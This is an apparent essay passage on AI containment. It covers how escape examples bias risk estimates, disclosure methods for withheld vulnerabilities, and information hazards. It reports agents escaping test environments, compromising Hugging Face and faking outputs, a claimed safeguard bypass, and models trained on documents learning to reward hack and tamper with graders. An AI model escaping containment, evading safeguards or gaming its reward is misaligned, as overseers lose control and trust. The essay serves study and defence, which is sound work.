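The sceptic only has to judge how likely the box is to fail, not design anything, but he may misjudge this if the causes he is shown keep him from thinking of others. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use such diagrams to assess complicated systems, but the experiment used a simpler failure, a car that wouldn't start.

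The full tree had seven main branches, including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues showed it to experienced mechanics and asked them to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start, then say how many belonged to each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches. The causes on those branches could still stop a car from starting, so the second group should have assigned all of those cases to "all other problems".

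The mechanics moved only about half as many cases to "all other problems" as they should have. For example, if the missing branches accounted for 40 cases out of 100, "all other problems" should have grown by 40 but would have grown by only about 20, and the mechanics would have wrongly assigned the other 20 to the causes still listed. People who weren't mechanics did much worse, so expertise helped, but it did not remove the error even though the mechanics must have known about the missing causes.

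*Where is the fault in fault-trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for this mistake. It had people list causes themselves, to see which came to mind, and sort causes into branches, to see whether the categories were unclear. It also varied how credible the tree's source seemed, because people who trust the source might sensibly assume that the tree includes every important cause. The broadest problem was that missing causes did not come to mind. Unclear categories sometimes made this worse, but trust in the source did not explain the mistake.

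This affects how the researcher can correct the sceptic in the conversation about gatekeepers. If he had merely trusted her to name the most dangerous route she knew, she could explain how she chose it. But if the other routes don't occur to him, that explanation won't help much, and she would have to mention some of them.

The fault-tree experiment is often awkward for people who want to withhold examples. Mechanics who saw a shorter tree did worse than mechanics who saw a longer one, which suggests that a list of escape routes should be longer, or should at least name the broad kinds it leaves out. Because everyone in the experiment saw a tree, it cannot show that people with a short list do worse than people with no list.

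### Naming causes raises the estimate

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains why adding branches has this effect. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge it more likely. Tversky and Koehler call spelling out the causes like this "unpacking".

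In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone hears it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

A description that names its parts has at least as much support as one that doesn't. Suppose "the box fails" has a support of 2 for the sceptic and "the box holds" has 6. He will put the chance of failure at 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Now the researcher asks about "failure through persuasion or in some other way". If he gives each half a support of 1.5, the total for failure rises to 3 and his estimate rises to 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. If she also names software flaws and misconfiguration, and each of the four parts gets a support of 1, his estimate becomes 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. He has learned no new facts about the box. (All the figures for support are invented.)

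So an example can narrow a listener's ideas and still increase his estimate of the danger, but only if he is still estimating the chance that the box fails in any way. In the original conversation, the sceptic had narrowed the question to persuasion, so once he had patched that route, he had no reason left to expect failure. The researcher might have avoided this by asking him for the chance of failure "through persuasion or in any other way", and asking again after the patch.

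A developer could also use unpacking, by describing the box as holding "because the gatekeeper refuses, because the AI never tries, or for some other reason". If that raises the support for "the box holds" from 6 to 9, and nobody has unpacked the failures, the sceptic's estimate falls from 25% to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%.

None of these estimates is necessarily right. Fischhoff and colleagues could show that the mechanics were inconsistent, because they assigned different numbers of cases to the same causes depending on the tree. Finding out which tree led to more accurate answers would require records of why cars actually fail to start, and nobody has comparable records for boxes holding very capable AI systems. A sceptic could fairly object that naming fifty escape routes inflates a researcher's estimate, just as naming none may keep it too low.

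Tversky and Koehler found that the distortion is smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 100 similar boxes would fail may therefore be better than asking for the chance that this one will. But this won't remove the distortion, since Fischhoff and colleagues asked about 100 cases and still found a large one.

### Lists that security analysts use

Security analysts already work from lists of known threats, and one experiment with such lists is more relevant to the question about boxed AIs than any study of cups. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) asked professionals in air traffic management to assess security risks. Those who weren't security experts used catalogues of threats and defences, while the security experts worked without them. The non-experts identified threats and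 defences of the same quality as the experts.

A catalogue seems to have made up for a lack of training, which is encouraging for people who want escape routes written down. But the two groups differed in expertise as well as in whether they had a catalogue, so the comparison cannot isolate the catalogue's effect or show whether the experts would have done better or worse with one. The main result also concerns the quality of the threats people found rather than their variety, and a group could find excellent threats that all came from the same few pages of the catalogue.

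In their comments, non-experts mostly worried about finding their way around the catalogue, and had more trouble the larger and less specific it was. Experts valued it because it gave them a common vocabulary and made them more confident that they hadn't forgotten anything. But they could still miss anything the catalogue left out. The mechanics with the pruned tree also had what looked like a complete list, which led them to underestimate what was missing.

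A catalogue for a box would have the same weakness if it resembled the best-known list of escape routes, on LessWrong's AI boxing page (also the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*). Five of the six routes listed there involve persuading, rewarding or threatening a person, and the sixth relies on unknown physics. The list omits ordinary software flaws and misconfigurations. The page also shows how much attention people have paid to persuasion. Besides Yudkowsky's games, it lists 26 that Justin Corwin ran without a time limit against people he had approached himself, and says that both men won many of their games but not all.

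The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was technical, but someone who had prepared for an escape by reading about those six routes would have spent most of their effort on gatekeepers.

There is only weak evidence that two decades of talk about persuasion had fixated people on it. The same page recommends physically isolating the AI and giving it no control of machinery, so its writers had evidently considered escapes that don't depend on a gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's 1998 reply about Java concerned a software flaw. The six routes also make more sense for the box their writers had in mind, where designers have sealed every other channel and the person at the screen is the obvious one left. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were in a test environment connected to other computers.

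No one knows what OpenAI's engineers would have done differently if nobody had ever played the AI-box game. They may never have read the page. Showing fixation would require comparing them with similar engineers who had not heard the examples, which can't be done with a single attack.

### An experiment on boxes

None of these researchers compared how people design containment for an AI with and without seeing examples of escape. Such an experiment would not be difficult to set up, and it wouldn't need a dangerous AI or a new method of attack.

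The researchers could build a small isolated computer system with a harmless program inside, and plant a dozen weaknesses of different kinds in its software, its settings and the procedures for the people who run it. They would then give security engineers a full description of the system and an hour to find weaknesses and propose repairs. Before starting, the engineers would be in one of four randomly chosen groups:

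- no example
- an example in which the AI persuades a gatekeeper
- the same example, with a request to look for weaknesses that don't involve a person
- an example of an uncommon technical weakness

Raters who didn't know which group an engineer belonged to would count the kinds of weakness each answer identified. For every group, they would have to leave out the two kinds that appear in the examples, because otherwise engineers who had read the examples would get credit for repeating them. The raters would also count how many of the planted weaknesses each set of repairs fixed, since one broad repair can fix more than several narrow ones.

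Each engineer would also estimate the chance that a team of attackers could get through the repaired system in a day, and the researchers would then let a team try. This would give the researchers a record of actual failures to compare with people's estimates, which the fault-tree study lacked. If engineers who had read an example gave higher estimates than the others, the researchers could check whether those estimates were also more accurate.

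The experiment would need more people than most of the experiments above. If engineers' scores had a standard deviation of two kinds of weakness, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one kind at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1² ≈ 63 people, or about 250 in all. Smith and colleagues had 20 in each group of their third experiment. Students would be easier to recruit than security engineers, but the fault-tree study found a difference between mechanics and other people, which is a good reason not to rely on students.

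Someone who thinks examples narrow thought should predict that the second group will find fewer kinds of weakness than the first, while someone who wants concrete descriptions should predict little difference in the number of kinds and better repairs from engineers who had an example. If the second group did badly but the third did as well as the first, researchers could keep giving examples and just add a sentence telling people to look elsewhere. The experimenters could also combine the answers of randomly chosen teams of five, since a narrower search by each engineer would matter much less if their colleagues were searching in other places.

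## Whether outsiders can trust a demonstration whose method is withheld

Anyone who keeps an escape route private, whether to avoid narrowing other people's thinking or to avoid helping an attacker, asks others to believe in a route they can't check. Under Yudkowsky's secrecy rule, readers had little evidence beyond the players' word. Computer security researchers face the same problem when they find a flaw in software that others depend on, and they have several ways to show that a flaw exists without revealing what it is.

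### From locks to coordinated disclosure

People argued about publishing weaknesses long before computers. In 1851 an American locksmith, Alfred Charles Hobbs, came to London for the Great Exhibition and opened a Chubb lock that was reputed to be unpickable. He then tried a Bramah lock whose makers had for decades offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. He took about fifty hours over a little more than two weeks, and arbitrators ruled that he had opened it fairly. Some people worried that discussing such weaknesses openly would teach burglars. Charles Tomlinson, who edited a treatise on locks two years later, replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than he could teach them.

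Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe the same split among computer security researchers. One camp holds that publishing a flaw teaches attackers how to exploit it. The other, the "Full Disclosure" movement, holds that people can protect themselves only from flaws they know about, and that publicity pushes companies to fix them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the disagreement to Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

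Most of the field has settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever owns the software, the owner prepares a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Many finders set a deadline after which they will publish even if the owner has done nothing, because a private report is easy to ignore. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cheesecloth* that when only the company knows about a flaw, it can disregard it or give it low priority while its customers keep using the software unaware.

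Publishing the details is still useful after a fix exists, because it helps defenders who need them for their own work. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the usual advice as waiting 30 days between releasing a fix and publishing the full details. The delay gives people time to install the fix before unskilled attackers can copy the method.

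This procedure would suit a software flaw in a box, because the developer could fix it within weeks. It suits persuasion less well, because no update will make a gatekeeper immune to argument, and an embargo that lasts until the problem is fixed might never end. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* considers a similar problem, a weakness in widely used cryptography, and concludes that finders may withhold the method when the weakness is hard to fix. Outsiders would then have to take the finder's word for years instead of weeks.

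### What a hash commitment proves

A finder can use the waiting time to put something on record. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code. To make a hash commitment, the finder does the following:

1. Write the report on the flaw.
2. Add a long random string to the end.
3. Run the report and the string through the hash function, and publish the resulting code.
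4. Once the flaw is fixed, publish the report and the string, so that anyone can run the same function and check that the code matches.

The random string stops people from guessing the report's text and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose a reader suspects that the report is a single sentence naming one of 10,000 products and one of 100 kinds of flaw. An ordinary computer could hash all million possible sentences in seconds and see which one matches. Adding a random 128-bit string multiplies the possibilities by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which makes them far too many to try. The string matters most for short reports, because a long technical report is hard to guess anyway.

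The finder also can't swap in a different report later, because that would require two texts with the same code. For a 224-bit code, finding such a pair would take around 2¹¹² attempts.

If a finder publishes a hash of a report and later reveals the report, anyone can check that this exact text existed when the hash appeared. They can't tell from the hash whether the text is true. A finder could hash ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many other hashes the same person published.

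Anthropic used hash commitments for unpatched flaws in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. Because withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify, they published hashes of several reports and promised to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw. One of the hashes covers a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart. Developers could use the same kind of software to contain a boxed AI, so this comes close to a demonstration of an escape whose method is withheld, although the model had not turned the flaw into a working attack.

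According to a footnote in the post, the hashed files "could be empty". In the earlier example about reported wins in the AI-box game, a reader's belief that persuasion could work rose from 10% to 57% if false reports came in 5% of the cases where it couldn't. A hash doesn't directly lower that 5%, because a false report can be hashed too. A promise to reveal the report by a certain date can lower it, since a finder with nothing to show will then be caught. In Anthropic's case the date is slightly less firm than it looks, because the 135 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw.

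Outsiders had some reason to distrust the April claims. The security blog flyingpenguin complained in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the 244-page system card, the developer's account of the model's abilities and risks, had no count or list of newly discovered flaws and no false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues did report one check, in which professional reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating of a flaw's severity in 89% of 198 reports.

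Anthropic has since published much of what the blogger wanted. On November 2, 2026, its public disclosures page listed 7,349 hash commitments (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model-generated findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. But no outside firm had checked 3,225 of those reports before they were sent, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

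The ledger also guards against revealing only the successes. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the page, labeled as withdrawn, so readers can count how many Anthropic has dropped. But Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records and says a date may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The hash therefore proves to outsiders only that the report existed by the day the hash became public.

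### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. A common illustration uses a colour-blind man with two balls, one red and one green, which look identical to him. His friend says that they differ. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. After she does so, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

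Cuéllar and colleagues built a tool, Cheesecloth, that does this for software flaws. The prover and the doubter both have the program, but only the prover has an input that makes it fail. Cheesecloth turns the program into an enormous set of equations that have a solution only if some input makes the program fail in a specified way. The prover then convinces the doubter, through many rounds of messages, that she knows a solution. He learns that the flaw exists and what general kind it is, but not where it is or how to trigger it.

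This is much stronger evidence than a hash, because an imaginary flaw would not satisfy the equations. Cuéllar and colleagues also had to define carefully what counts as a failure. Many tools that look for leaks of private data raise an alarm whenever a program might leak, which is useful to a programmer who can investigate. A doubter who sees only the proof can't investigate, so Cheesecloth accepts a leak only when the data actually gets out.

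They tested the tool on old versions of three real programs with known flaws. One was OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic and once had a notorious leak called Heartbleed. The others, GRIT and FFmpeg, process graphics and video.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the proof has to account for every step the program takes. One earlier approach simulated every type of instruction at every step, which is very slow. Some faster ones made the prover publish a limit on how often each loop in the program could run, which reveals something about the flaw. Checking directly for every memory error would also have added a prohibitive amount of work. Cheesecloth avoids much of this, but for some programs people still had to divide up the code by hand.

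For a boxed AI, the method would work best on a flaw in published isolation software. Misconfiguration is harder to prove, because the proof concerns a simulated copy of the program and its surroundings, while the mistake is in how somebody set up the real machines. The method can't show that a gatekeeper would give in, because nobody can write equations for that. If the developer keeps the box's code secret, someone who finds a flaw could still prove it to the developer but not to the public.

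Google tried the idea on a much larger audience in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the codes that protect cryptocurrencies using about a twentieth as many physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) as earlier estimates. Babbush and Neven explain that they didn't want to give attackers a plan, but that an unsupported claim could also do damage by frightening people who hold the currencies. So Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a design of the stated size for the crucial step. The proof covers a program that ran the secret design on 9,024 random inputs and checked each answer. A design that failed on one input in a thousand would have only about a 0.01% chance of passing every test.

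A little over two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a false proof that passed Google's check. It certified a design that used none of the most demanding operations, although no such design existed and Google's designs needed more than two million of them. The false proof exploited errors in the checking program. Google had switched off some safety checks there, which Trail of Bits thinks it did to save computation, so the amount of computation these proofs need probably contributed to the vulnerability. Google has fixed the errors, and its scientific claims stand. But for those two weeks, anyone who accepted Google's proof was also trusting faulty code. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than in scientific experts.

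The secret lasted two months. In the blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Google researcher Gidney (2026) says that André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, worked out a design that needs similar resources by reading the team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly, and he gives three reasons why a zero-knowledge proof is a poor way to keep a secret. Announcing that you have a solution and won't share it draws attention to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. And a criminal or hostile state can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

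All three apply to escape routes. An attacker who saw a convincing proof that a particular box has a way out would know which box to study. Gidney's method was unusually hard to keep secret because the team had already published its main ingredients, and a flaw in a company's private code might stay hidden for longer. Still, whoever finds the flaw would be wise to assume that publishing a proof leaves the owner only a few months to act.

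### Letting an inspector see everything

The remaining option is to show the evidence to an inspector whom both sides trust, and let the inspector report on it. A good inspector can judge things that no equation covers, such as why an AI system did what it did. OpenAI tried this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By July 29, it had announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

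Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. They also interviewed nine researchers. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't run the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

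Their agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. METR had earlier said that a full investigation should also look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the planned fixes would address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

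OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, which allowed them to publish thirty. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and background on how the main model was trained and used. Its usual reason was to protect intellectual property rather than to avoid the danger of describing an attack, and the published report covers the agents' conduct at length. A reader has to judge commercial secrecy differently from secrecy for safety, because a company can have commercial reasons to hide something that would be safe to print.

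The report addresses this in one sentence on its first page, which says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The sentence is useful because readers learn how much the cuts matter without learning what was cut, and because the investigators' reputations would suffer if it were false.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample of the records. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI let them return and supplied a much broader one. They then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. If a tenth of all the messages had come from agents missing from the records, the 100 would almost certainly have included some of those. They concluded that the agents they had records for wrote well over 95% of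 the relevant messages.

Even with this much access, the investigation had other weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the records, agents had faked some of the output, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

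A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, with laws to compel companies that refuse. The complaint seems fair about what the public can conclude from an investigation the company invited, but it is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the findings, many of which embarrassed OpenAI.

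In the AI-box example, an inspector who cut the false-report rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of false reports from 45 to 9. With 60 true reports, the reader's estimate that a given report is true would rise from 57% to 87%. Even an imperfect inspector can therefore be worth having, though the gain shrinks if the company can choose both the inspector and what the inspector publishes.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, August 26. The company said that models running with reduced safeguards had got around the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The longer technical report contains some damaging admissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act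 on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. It also reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

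Outsiders can put a good deal of trust in these admissions, because a company has little reason to invent them, but they should be more careful with claims that make the company look good. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also states that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one set of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their agreement didn't cover testing this, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

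### A claimed bypass and a letter without details

On June 12, 2026, the US government acted on a claimed demonstration that hardly anyone could examine. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, the rules on what technology may go to foreigners.

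Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, but the company had also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed led to the order. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass.

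The government said much less in public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government's reasoning came out through unnamed sources. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Axios article in which someone familiar with the administration's thinking said that the matter might come down to an attitude fix, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

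On the first day, outsiders could do little except decide whom to believe. Within four days they also had the opinion of Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. Anthropic had given her the report, and she said the company was not paying her. She concluded that the report showed "the model working as intended" on defensive work, and that nobody could remove the ability in question without making the model worse at fixing software. Willison had called the order "nuts" when it arrived. He now had a specific reason for thinking so, and he called the case for it absurd.

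The new information changed the subject of the argument more than it changed people's positions. At first people argued about whether a bypass existed. After Moussouris read the report, they argued about whether what it described counted as a bypass, and whether it mattered. A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped with that. Anthropic had said when it launched Fable 5 that some narrow bypasses probably existed, as they do for every company's models, so people would have learned nothing new from a proof that one existed. They needed to know how much harm it could do, and somebody had to see the method to judge that.

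Moussouris's judgment also has limits. Anthropic chose her and what to send her, and could say only that it believed the order was based on the report. If officials had other evidence, she didn't assess it. An inspector picked jointly by the government and Anthropic would have been more convincing to people who trusted neither.

### Who needs the method

The owner of a box needs the whole method to make repairs. An engineer can't fix a flaw from a hash of the method, and a proof that a flaw exists somewhere in a million lines of code is not much more useful. Anthropic could comply with the June 12 letter by switching off its models, but it couldn't fix anything from the letter alone. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to protect people should therefore send the owner everything, however little she tells anyone else.

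The owner's customers mostly need to know whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they should stop using the product in the meantime. If the flaw is in public software, a zero-knowledge proof can show that it is real, and someone who has seen the details can answer the other two questions. This is how Google tried to give defenders what they needed for planning. Regulators may have to decide whether to shut a system down, so they also need to know what the method can achieve. They could send an inspector or read the report in confidence.

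Other researchers will eventually want the method, even if they believe the claim. Trail of Bits could find the errors in Google's checking program only because Google had published it, and Google's proof is more reliable as a result. Designers of other boxes will also want the method, because they can't tell whether their own boxes share a flaw if all they have is proof that a rival's box has one.

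The sceptic who asked how a boxed AI could get out needs the least detail. If he claims that a particular design has no software flaws, a zero-knowledge proof that it has one is enough to refute him. Cryptography can't help much if he claims that no gatekeeper would give in. He would then want someone he trusts to read the chat log and tell him whether the gatekeeper was really trying to refuse.

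## Whether published descriptions make escape more likely

Showing a chat log to only one trusted reader keeps it off the open web, where criminals can read it and AI companies can collect it as training data. Some people would be just as cautious with nearly any new description of how an AI could escape. Whether they are right depends on how much the description adds to what readers already know, and on whether training an AI on it changes the AI's behavior.

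### Details, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts information hazards by how true information leads to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader can fill in, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even if everything about it is already public.

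In these terms, a working escape method is a data hazard if it exploits a flaw that hasn't been fixed in a product, while "an AI might persuade its gatekeeper" is only an old idea. A widely read article that ranked the known escape routes by how well they work could create an attention hazard even if it contained nothing new.

Bostrom worries about drawing attention to dangerous ideas because an adversary has countless options and must find a good one. For illustration, suppose there are 100 ways to attack a box, only one works, and the adversary can try ten before someone notices. If it chooses at random, it succeeds 10% of the time. If public discussion narrows its choice to 20 that include the right one, it succeeds 50% of the time. But if the discussion leads it to 20 that developers have already closed, it fails. People who have seen an example tend to look for similar ideas, and an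 adversary may do the same, so some descriptions could waste its time.

The organisation Nonlinear reviewed writing on information hazards. Its review mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but began happening all at once after publicity. It also summarises an argument for discussing risks openly while leaving out technical details. The argument is that defenders need a full list of dangers while an attacker needs only one, so a list should help defenders more.

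One reply in the review is that many attackers are not sophisticated. An ordinary criminal may never think of something that experts find obvious, but could learn it from them, and in some cases the general idea is most of the danger. Publishing is also irreversible, while someone who keeps quiet can still publish later. The point about unsophisticated attackers may apply to AI systems too, since a moderately capable one might follow a description of an escape route it would not have found itself.

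Withholding descriptions can also do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because they make it seem valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Nonlinear's review adds that nobody knows how often this happens, since successful suppression goes unnoticed. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that in biology, saying "Info hazard!" ends discussions, and nobody can explain the objection without revealing the hazard. Outsiders who wanted to review the design of a box could run into the same problem.

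### When a poor example puts people off

A bad description can also do harm by making people complacent. Nonlinear's review lists this among the risks of sharing information and calls it idea inoculation. Commenters on *Idea inoculation inferential distance*, a LessWrong post that is no longer online, explained that someone who hears a hasty or clumsy version of a complicated idea remembers that version. When they later hear a better one, they mistake it for the one they already rejected. One commenter had seen something similar in students, who lose interest after a simplified version because they think they've "got it".

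If the researcher had answered the sceptic with a far-fetched escape from a film, the sceptic might have dismissed the whole subject as fiction and stopped listening before she mentioned misconfiguration. This would be worse than fixation, because a fixated listener at least keeps looking for weaknesses.

There is little direct evidence that this happens. Psychologists study inoculation, but CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes a more deliberate procedure, in which researchers warn people that someone will try to manipulate them, show them a weakened form of the argument, and refute it persuasively. A sceptic who hears a poor example gets no warning and has to supply the refutation himself. *Effective outreach evaluating idea innoculation*, a proposal for research on the question, says that people form lasting first impressions of other people, but that it is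 unclear whether they do so with ideas, especially ideas from someone they trust. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out the opposite effect, that people sometimes warm to an idea simply because they keep meeting it.

Even if idea inoculation is common, it is a poor reason to avoid examples, because saying "It will be so clever that it finds a way" can put a listener off as badly as a silly story. Idea inoculation is mostly a reason to prepare a good example before the conversation starts.

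### Knowledge and tendencies

Training on a published description of escape could give an AI knowledge that would help it escape, such as which software tends to have flaws or how developers watch for misbehaviour. It could also make the AI more likely to try. Either effect could occur without the other, so an AI might know every published route and never attempt one.

Different texts would matter for each effect. A technical report on a flaw supplies useful knowledge without describing what AI systems want, while a novel with an absurd escape portrays an AI that wants to get out but supplies no useful knowledge. Bostrom considers only true information, which excludes the novel, but he also describes a "template hazard", in which people pick up habits from a bad role model without noticing. The worry about tendencies is roughly the same, with an AI as the imitator.

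In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking changes its tendency to do it. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing what the measure was meant to encourage. The researchers had an AI model write two sets of documents in the style of ordinary web pages and papers. One set, with 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), described a world in which Anthropic's model, Claude, reward hacks whenever it can. The other, with 92.3 million tokens, described a world in which Claude never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but never showed Claude doing it.

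Hu and colleagues then trained several models on one set or the other, going through it three times. These were raw models, which had not yet had the later training that turns them into well-behaved assistants. The team gave them three tests:

- office-style tasks with slightly leading requests, such as writing a glowing product review, to see whether the model would exaggerate
- political questions from users who had described their own politics, to see whether it would tell them what they wanted to hear
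- programming problems in which it could tamper with the code that graded its answers

On the first test, reading that Claude games the measures used to score it raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while reading the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. The rate for Haiku, a separate model, started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%, depending on which claim it read. One of the other models showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The documents changed the models' reasoning more than their actions. The largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its answers before reading the documents and in 7.3% afterwards.

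For the other two tests, the team first gave Haiku a little training in how to format its answers. The version trained on documents about a cheating Claude flattered users more, and it tried to tamper with the grading code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version trained on neither set of documents. So the documents had some effect on serious misbehaviour, which remained very rare.

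More realistic later training removed the increase in tampering and nearly all of the increase in deception, although small effects on reward hacking and flattery remained after some versions of it. In another experiment, the team rewarded models for cheating after later training had made their reasoning about reward rare. All of them cheated more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. Later training may therefore have hidden some of what the models learned from the documents.

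Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used a very large amount of text and put all of it at the end of the raw model's training, where it would be unusually prominent. The set about a cheating Claude also repeated just seven claims, including that Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance". People who write about AI risk make much more varied claims and often disagree with each other.

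### The case for keeping threat models private

About a week later, a forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, drew the lesson that it would be safer to describe a new danger only to people who can do something about it. A threat model is an account of how a particular kind of harm could come about. The reasoning was that if companies train AI on public text, and text about a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely, then describing a danger publicly might help to cause it.

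The post then gives four reasons for calm. One is the amount of text, since 150 million tokens is about 112 million words, or some 75,000 posts of 1,500 words. Hu and colleagues found that most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but that is still about 29,000 posts. They saw some change at their earliest measurement, after about 14 million tokens. Ten people each writing one post a week would need nearly 14 years to produce those 14 million tokens.

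Another reason is that later training removed most of the effect, so a company that knows about a danger can train against it. Documents about a well-behaved Claude also reduced reward hacking, which suggests that people could publish more of them. The last reason is that the important dangers may already be public, but the author doubts this because people will be able to describe threats more realistically as advanced AI gets closer. An AI that had read today's work on biological threats would worry the author much more than one that had read work from the early 2000s.

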